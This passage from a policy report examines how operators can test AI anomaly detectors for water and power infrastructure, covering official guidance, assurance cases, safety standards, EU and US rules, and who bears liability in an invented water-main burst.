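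After a 46-week live trial, the company still can't say what share of real attacks the detector will catch. It has good evidence about false alarms and fair evidence about ten kinds of attack. That is enough for the decision it faces, because a mistake would do little harm, but it would not justify letting the detector shut off the water.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Official advice follows a similar order but leaves most of the numbers to the operator. Nine agencies from seven countries produced CISA and ASD’s ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December 2025. They organise it around four principles:

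- understand AI, including its risks and what staff need to know to question its output;
- consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established tool would do;
- establish governance and assurance, which includes testing and clear roles;
- embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that the plant can keep running when the AI fails.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, where rough tests allow quick changes, and then on more realistic systems with real hardware. They say an operator should try the AI in production only after sufficient testing on those systems, but they don't define "sufficient".

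Their worked example is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Success would mean 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The data must not use more than 80% of the network's capacity. False alarms must be "rare", but the example gives no figure for them and sets no limit on missed failures. The only risk it names is that the company might replace equipment too early.

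A 25% fall in downtime would also be weak evidence over a short period. Suppose the company's generators break down four times a year on average, and each breakdown lasts about the same time. Even if the AI had no effect, there would be a 43% chance of three or fewer breakdowns in the following year, which would cut downtime by about 25% or more.

Elsewhere the agencies give advice that would fill part of this gap. They tell operators to find out how often a system produces false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose the company has 50 generators and the AI checks each one weekly, making 2,600 checks a year. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise about 26 false alarms a year and at most four correct ones. A manager could then decide whether 26 needless inspections count as rare.

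The agencies also want operators to set thresholds, as the water company did, for returning to a non-AI system when performance or safety falls too low. They don't suggest values, which is reasonable because the advice covers every kind of plant, but an operator could set a threshold so lax that no failure would trigger it and still claim to follow the advice.

They prefer that the plant push readings out to the AI, with no standing connection from the AI back into the plant. An intruder who takes over the AI's computer then can't use it to reach the pumps. The AI can't control anything either, so this setup suits detectors that only advise. Their alarms need another route to the control room.

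The guidance is firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies say this is because these models can invent plausible but false information. They also note that engineers usually build randomness into the output, so the same question can get different answers. This would make even a simple acceptance test hard to repeat.

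All of this is voluntary, and the document doesn't create new duties or override existing ones. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it, along with Australian infrastructure organisations. Every named company except BP sells security products. That may have made the advice more practical, but it gave them no reason to ask for strict error limits.

### Assurance cases

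An operator can use an assurance case to explain why test results justify trusting a system. It has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. The water company might claim that the detector is reliable enough to send a technician to check a gauge. Its evidence includes the 12 false alarms in 20 weeks. In its argument, the company has to explain why those 20 weeks represent the rest of the year, and a reviewer might object that they included no winter.

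In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building such cases for machine learning. Each of its six stages produces a separate part of the argument. The questions in the table apply these stages to the water company.

| Stage | Question for the water company |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which decision depends on the detector, and at which sites? |
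| Safety requirements | How many attacks must it catch, how quickly, and with how many false alarms? |
| Data | Do the recordings cover every season and cleaning cycle, and could they contain an attack? |
| Model learning | Why did the developers choose this model and these settings? |
| Verification | Does it meet the requirements on attacks the developers have never seen? |
| Deployment | Does it still work on live data, and who will notice if it stops? |

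A team may have to return to an earlier stage. When the new cleaning schedule caused false alarms, the company had to go back to the data stage and then repeat the verification. AMLAS also requires the verification data to be kept from the people who build the model, so the company's engineers needed 60 new attacks for the second verification.

York's researchers were thinking of systems such as self-driving vehicles. Unlike a pedestrian near a self-driving car, an attacker may study a threat detector to find out when it will fail to detect them. An assurance case for a threat detector therefore needs an extra claim about attackers who adapt, and the evidence for that claim will usually be weak.

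A well-organised safety argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed its safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An operator whose plant has never had a known attack could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to pay someone to look for unsupported steps in the argument, and to credit them for each one they find.

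### Why functional-safety standards fit poorly

Engineers have certified emergency shutdown systems for decades without waiting for 299 emergencies. Many of them use IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a system operating correctly. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means it fails less than once in 10 demands, SIL 2 less than once in 100, SIL 3 less than once in 1,000 and SIL 4 less than once in 10,000. Showing SIL 2 by trial alone would take the same 299 events, and showing SIL 4 would take nearly 30,000.

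Engineers avoid these trials by assessing hardware and software separately. Hardware wears out at rates they can estimate from large numbers of identical parts, so they can calculate how often a valve or relay will fail. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, and engineers try to prevent them by writing a precise specification, reviewing the code against it and testing each requirement.

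This second half of the method doesn't work for a learned detector. Nobody can fully specify what "abnormal" means for 60 sensors, which is why the company used machine learning. The program that runs an autoencoder may be short and free of errors, while the numbers the autoencoder learned from data are wrong for a cold night in February. Testing every line of the code won't reveal that error. Retraining also changes many of those numbers at once, so engineers can't retest only the part that changed.

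The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. Voting on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

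The new edition clarifies how it applies to AI but leaves the detailed requirements to other documents. BSI, the British standards body, has posted a draft of the edition's scope, which sorts software into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can make up for what they lack. For class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. The draft applies the standard to class I, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware the software runs on. A fixed PCA model would probably be easier to place in class I than an autoencoder, and a language model might well belong in class III.

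TS 22440 is still in preparation. It builds on a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which describes methods but sets no requirements. The new specification will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for its first part from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples of application, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. BSI says the project is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt.

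Even the finished documents may not help much with a threat detector. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but otherwise leaves security to other standards, mainly the IEC 62443 series. The draft scope also excludes some systems that need less reliability than SIL 1, and many detectors that only advise an operator would probably fall below that level.

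The 2024 report describes one arrangement that operators can already use, in which a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls. Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a tank and would let the tank overflow once in 100 risky situations. A float switch cuts the pump's power when the water gets too high, and it fails one time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows once in 100,000 risky situations. Showing that the AI alone is that reliable would take about 300,000 risky situations without a failure, whereas a technician can test the float switch in an afternoon. The operator must make sure that the AI can't disable the switch and that the two don't depend on the same level sensor.

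### NIST's unfinished work

NIST has several relevant projects, but none yet defines how reliable an operator's system must be. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. The profile will adapt NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk to infrastructure with old equipment, scattered sites and a need for predictable behaviour. One example in the note is a plant monitoring system that checks for conditions outside the range in which it has been verified. Such a check could have helped the water company on its cleaning nights. The note contains aims and a request for contributions from industry, but no test procedures or error limits.

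NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation decides what it wants to know, then assembles test events and tools to measure it. The framework covers every kind of AI, from statistical models to agents, so an operator would still have to supply the test attacks and set the limit on alarms. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

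NIST is also revising its guide to OT security. When it first asked for comments, NIST proposed new guidance on AI, machine learning and the detection of anomalous behaviour. The announcement of the draft in September 2026 lists more guidance on network monitoring and detection but doesn't mention AI. NIST accepted comments until 30 November. Another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026. (Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications, so later versions may have different titles.)

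### When the supplier keeps the details secret

Most operators buy a detector instead of building one, and the supplier may not reveal how it works or what data it was trained on. According to MeriTalk, a NIST official said that cybersecurity leaders at a workshop had named the need for transparency, including about how a model was trained, as the one thing holding them back from adopting AI.

Secrecy doesn't prevent the most useful tests. The water company could count false alarms and stage attacks without seeing any code. But it couldn't tell whether the supplier had trained the detector on attacks similar to the staged ones, which would make the detector look better than it is. It also might not know that the supplier had changed the model, which would make the old results unreliable.

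Licence terms can be a bigger obstacle than secret code. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then forbade customers to publish such tests without permission, and other software companies copied the clause. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, had a similar ban on publishing test results and reviews until a New York court ruled against it in 2003. Where such a clause holds, 30 utilities could each run a good trial of the same detector without being able to learn from each other's results.

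Suppliers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows a detector's inputs and threshold can practise against a copy, and training data from one customer may reveal how its plant works. Neither reason justifies withholding the detection rate for each broad kind of attack or the number of false alarms a day. An independent laboratory could test products under a confidentiality agreement and publish only those figures, the version number and the number of verdicts per day. It would have to keep its test attacks secret from suppliers and replace them regularly, or suppliers would tune their products to pass.

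CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to demand explicit details of AI features, a list of software components, control over who uses their data, and the ability to switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Their list doesn't include measured error rates or the right to share test results. Access becomes more urgent after an incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems and know which supplier is responsible for what.

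An operator has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for permission to stage attacks, keep the logs, and share the results with its regulator and other customers. It should also ask for notice of every change to the model and the right to keep the old version for a time. If the supplier updates the detector every month and a live trial takes 20 weeks, the operator will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It can instead run the old and new versions on the same recordings and the same 60 attacks, which may take only a few hours, and save the live trial for updates that change the results.

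## Who answers for a missed warning or a needless shutdown?

The utility usually answers first, because it sets the threshold and serves the people who suffer the harm. The supplier can share liability if a flaw in its software injures someone. European and American rules require records, oversight and plans, but they don't set a minimum detection rate for a model.

### A burst that nobody noticed

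Suppose a European water company buys a detector that scores its pressure and flow readings every minute, from 0 to 1. In trials at the supplier's recommended alarm threshold of 0.60, the detector caught 51 of 60 staged events, or 85%, and raised three false alarms a week. Staff complained, so the company's engineers raised the threshold to 0.80, which cut false alarms to one every two weeks. They didn't repeat the staged tests, which would have shown that the detector now caught only 39 of the 60 events, or 65%. The company still promises 85% in the monitoring plan that the regulator approved a year earlier.

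At 2:10 one winter night, a water main bursts. The AI's score rises to 0.72, which is below its alarm threshold, so it raises no alarm. At 2:50 an old low-pressure alarm with a fixed limit goes off, but the operator has seen its sensor fail twice this month and waits 50 minutes before phoning a technician. By then the low pressure has drawn dirty groundwater into the pipes, and 200 people fall ill.

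| Who | What might have prevented the harm | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Warning customers that the detector misses far more events above 0.60 | Test results at several thresholds, the manual, the version history |
| Water company | Repeating the staged tests before raising the threshold | A log of the change, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it |
| Operator on shift | Phoning a technician at 2:50 | Times of alarms and calls, and what the screen showed |
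| Regulator | Requiring the company to report threshold changes | The plan as submitted, and the regulator's questions about it |

Engineers can check whether the threshold mattered by replaying the night's data. A score of 0.72 would have set off an alarm at the old threshold, 40 minutes before the low-pressure alarm. But they need the score, the readings and the exact version of the model. If the company stored only alarms, it would look as if the model had detected nothing, and the company could blame the supplier.

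Even if the higher threshold caused the delay, the company wasn't necessarily careless. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under this test, which is the cost-loss rule in legal form, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the loss. Keeping the old threshold would have meant 130 more false alarms a year, or €26,000 at €200 per check, but it would also have caught another 20% of serious bursts. If a serious burst happens every ten years and an early warning saves €5 million, the old threshold was worth €100,000 a year, and raising it was careless. At one burst every 50 years, it was worth only €20,000 a year, less than the cost of the extra checks, and raising it was reasonable.

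The company has probably had too few serious bursts to know which figure is right, so a court may pay more attention to how the company made the decision. Raising the threshold without a new test would look bad whichever figure is right, because the test was cheap.

### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

For infrastructure, the EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, point 2, these include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

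Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. It excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

The first two rows of the table follow examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The other two are inferences from the Act and the recital.

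| Tool | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack detector that reads only network traffic | Not high-risk | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Water-pressure monitor | High-risk | It protects the supply of drinking water |
| One tool for both attacks and pressure faults | Probably high-risk | Cybersecurity is not its only purpose |
| Attack detector that reads pressure and flow | Unclear | Its purpose is cybersecurity, but it monitors the physical process |

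A supplier could try to keep the attack-detection half of a combined tool outside the rules by selling it as a separate product. That would be hard for a tool like griDNA, which merges network traffic and physical measurements before computing a score.

The last row is unclear because the Commission's example of an excluded detector monitors network traffic and operates independently of the grid's control systems. A detector that reads a plant's pressure sensors fits this description less well. The case for calling it high-risk is stronger if it can also close a valve, because a malfunction could then cut off the water. Under the amended Act, an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. A court would have to reconcile that rule with the recital's exception for cybersecurity.

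The Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes a system that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the system supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. But it excludes a system that looks for such anomalies so that a human operator can check them, and another that warns a control centre of a coming outage. A European utility that used a forecast like PG&E's to decide on shutoffs could find examples to support either classing the forecast as high-risk or excluding it.

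The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because the warning is "not essential for the safe operation of the system". That reason is also weak, because recital 55 defines safety components as things the infrastructure can function without. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page even treats a system that spots overweight objects on weak bridges as high-risk, though managing the bridge doesn't require it. The Commission's better argument is that an outage warning protects the grid only indirectly, through the person who reads it, but many pressure monitors also depend on someone reading them.

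The examples may still change. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the Commission still called them a draft on its website in September. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

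### Who escapes the rules

Under the draft, a system is high-risk under point 2 only if its user is a "critical entity", a company that a national government has designated under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in the next. In September 2025 most governments had not yet implemented that directive, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that a company need not tell its supplier whether it has this status. It can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents, which a company without the status could also do.

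Point 2 doesn't mention railways, although AI built into regulated rail products can be high-risk under another part of the Act. The Commission also says the gas category does not include oil pipelines, so a machine-learning leak detector on a European oil pipeline like the one at Marshall would fall outside point 2.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and user must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption could discourage a private water company from redesigning a detector that has drifted, because a significant redesign would end the exemption.

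### What a high-risk system requires

A supplier of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, build in automatic logging, and state its accuracy in the instructions. For infrastructure systems under point 2, the supplier normally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. It could truthfully declare a low detection rate, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

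The company that uses the system has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The water company broke the instructions if they required a threshold of 0.60, but it could say that it had followed them if they left the choice to the customer.

Attacks can last longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The intruders in Littleton, Massachusetts, were in the utility's network for more than 300 days, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of how they got in.

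The oversight rules require the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override it. These rules help more with false alarms than with missed events. The detector raised no alarm on the night of the burst, so the operator had nothing to override.

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 exempts systems under point 2, so the water company doesn't have to check, for example, whether its detector misses more bursts in poorer districts with fewer sensors. Such a check may be worthwhile, because Vilgalys found that two Californian utilities cut power more often in poorer areas.

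### When the customer becomes the supplier

Suppose instead that the supplier had sold the detector only for cybersecurity, and the water company decided to use it to detect bursts as well. Modulos, which sells compliance software, points out in its blog post *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) that a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. The water company would then have to document and test a model it didn't build.

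Under the Omnibus, the original supplier would have to provide documentation, access for testing, and information about the model's "known limitations and failure modes". A supplier that breaks this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, which could take only a sentence in the manual. The water company could then have to meet all its duties without getting any of this information.

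### If an intruder had opened a valve

The AI Act leaves most attack detectors to cybersecurity law. The main law for operators is NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that countries apply through their own legislation. Its list of *Annex I sectors of high criticality* includes suppliers of drinking water. NIS2 requires companies to manage cyber risks, including risks from their suppliers, and makes top management responsible for approving and overseeing the measures. It doesn't require machine learning or a particular detection rate.

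Companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If an intruder had caused the pressure drop by opening a valve and staff had mistaken it for a burst, they might not have reported a cyber incident. The smaller Polish heating plant made this kind of mistake.

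The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will separately require the supplier to protect the detector against hackers and fix vulnerabilities in it. The law's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A detector could meet them and still be poor at finding hackers elsewhere in the plant.

### Suing over a defective model

The 200 people who fell ill might use the *EU product liability directive* (2024), which lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Recital 13 makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product however the maker supplies it.

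The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording in May from "after 9 December", which would have excluded products first sold on that day. Older products generally remain under the previous rules.

Several provisions would help the claimants. EUbusiness notes that the rules ease the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove in the normal way. According to the law firm Reed Smith, companies cannot exclude or limit their liability by contract. The consultancy IBF Solutions says a maker who still controls a product after selling it cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, if a missing safety update caused it. This last rule matters for a detector that the supplier updates remotely.

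But the claimants would still have to establish what counts as a defect in a product that everyone expects to fail sometimes. A detector that catches 85% of bursts misses 15% even when it works as promised, so one miss is little evidence of a defect. The claim would be much stronger if the supplier's other customers reported that the detector had missed three out of five similar bursts at the recommended threshold, because a detector that really caught 85% would do that badly only about 3% of the time. In this case, the supplier would also point out that the company had raised the threshold.

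The claimants may not need to mention the detector. The directive also counts raw materials as products, so they could argue that the contaminated tap water was itself defective and sue the water company.

The directive helps much less after a needless shutdown. Suppose the company responds to the illness by lowering the threshold to 0.50 and telling operators to close valves at once. A false alarm then leaves 8,000 homes without water for a day. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not the earnings a café loses because it has to close. It also covers only harm to natural persons, so the water company can't use it against the supplier and would have to rely on its contract.

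### American rules and approved plans

In the United States, auditors check whether a utility has and follows the documented process required by CIP-015, the grid standard on internal network monitoring. The standard doesn't cover what share of attacks the process catches. A utility only has to keep data on activity it has judged anomalous, so if its detector missed an attack, it might have deleted the data that could show why.

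State regulators look more closely at fire models. In California, according to *Wildfire Policy for Electric Utilities* (Haghighat Manesh, Jones and colleagues, 2026), utilities must explain their models' assumptions, submit data every quarter, document independent reviews of the models, and say what would trigger a third-party review. The researchers consider this the strongest framework centred on utilities, and argue that regulators can't trace a model's results without such data. Their other main conclusion is that utility regulation alone can't control the risk of catastrophic fires, because building codes, insurance and land use also affect it. But the researchers all work for PG&E, and this second conclusion would spread responsibility more widely.

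When California's wildfire-safety regulator approves a plan, it accepts the utility's proposed work and account of the risks, but doesn't certify that the model's probabilities are correct. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board notes that regulatory requirements also influence how utilities produce and use the model's results. If the state requires utilities to rank lines by average loss, it is partly responsible when the ranking obscures the risk of a rare fire that could destroy a town.

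Britain doesn't certify models either. In 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It offers good practice on governance, risk and staff skills, while companies remain answerable under their existing licences and the law. British network companies also owe customers fixed compensation for many long power cuts, even if no one was careless. A company could therefore owe money for a needless shutdown without an inquiry into its model.

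### Who pays when the utility is a monopoly

A monopoly utility usually recovers its approved costs through its tariffs, so customers pay for the detector whether it works or not. If a private utility is fined, its shareholders can end up paying if the regulator forbids the company to recover the fine from customers. A city-owned water company has no private shareholders, so the city's residents would pay the fine through their bills or taxes.

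Tariff rules can also favour construction over better warnings. Many utilities earn a return on the capital they invest, but recover the cost of staff and software subscriptions without a profit. If the allowed return is 10%, spending $10 million on insulated power lines earns a utility about $1 million in the first year, while spending the same amount on forecasters earns it no profit. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company will use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than its cost of finance. Haghighat Manesh and colleagues report that some regulators expect utilities to justify proposed investments with modelled reductions in risk. A utility that wants to build more therefore benefits from a model that shows high risk.

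A utility can also owe far more for a fire than for a shutoff. PG&E agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims of fires from 2015 to 2018, whereas its net penalty for the 2019 shutoffs was $20 million. Those fires did far more harm, so a large gap is reasonable. But customers also have few ways to claim compensation for a shutoff. In 2023 the California Supreme Court blocked a $2.5 billion class action by Anthony Gantner, who argued that PG&E's poor maintenance had made the 2019 shutoffs necessary. The court held that the suit would interfere with the state regulator's authority. A utility that expects billions in claims after a fire and little after a shutoff has a reason to cut power too often.

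An approved plan can weaken the incentive to prevent fires. Under a 2019 California law, AB 1054, the regulator presumes that a utility with a valid safety certificate acted reasonably before a fire, unless someone raises serious doubt. The certificate requires an approved wildfire plan. The presumption affects whether shareholders bear the cost of the fire, not whether victims can claim. Idaho and Wyoming passed laws in 2025 that do make it harder for victims to win a claim against a utility that followed its approved plan.

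Without these protections, a utility could face ruin after every fire and might be unable to borrow money, and customers would pay for that too. But a protected utility could keep using an approved model after its own engineers found that it underestimated the danger. Regulators could prevent this by making the protection depend on prompt reports of known errors and threshold changes. In the invented case, the water company would then lose its protection because it still promised 85% in its plan.

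### Should the supplier share the bill?

A utility could be made strictly responsible, which means it would pay whether or not it was careless. One argument for this is that the utility controls most of what can go wrong after installation. It chooses the detector, the threshold, the number of staff and the backup alarms. Victims would also know whom to sue, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether serious bursts happen every ten years or every 50. The utility could protect itself by demanding compensation terms from the supplier before it signs.

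That last argument assumes the utility can bargain. A small water company may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and it can't repair a flaw in a model it can't inspect. Suppose a flaw will cost 30 utilities an average of €50,000 each over the life of the product, and the supplier could fix it for €500,000. Together the utilities would lose €1.5 million, but none would pay for the repair alone. If the supplier had to bear 40% of the losses, it would save €600,000 by spending €500,000. The utilities would still bear the other 60%, so they would have a reason to choose their thresholds carefully.

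When a utility and its AI supplier share liability, victims may wait years for compensation while the companies blame each other. The law could avoid this delay by making the utility compensate victims first and then letting it recover part of the money from the supplier. The supplier should have to contribute if it overstated the detection rate, hid a known weakness or changed the model without notice. The utility would need the right to see the supplier's test results, because it could rarely prove any of these without them.

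Under this arrangement, the water company would pay the 200 people who fell ill. It would probably also bear most of the final cost, because it raised the threshold without a test. It could recover part of the cost from the supplier if the supplier knew how many more events the detector would miss with a threshold above 0.60 and didn't tell its customers. The operator should not have to pay, even though an earlier call might have helped, because the company had tolerated a faulty sensor. If the company had also set no time limit for checking an alarm, that would be another failure on its part. The regulator would rarely owe damages, but it should have to publish what it asked about the 85% figure before it approved the plan.
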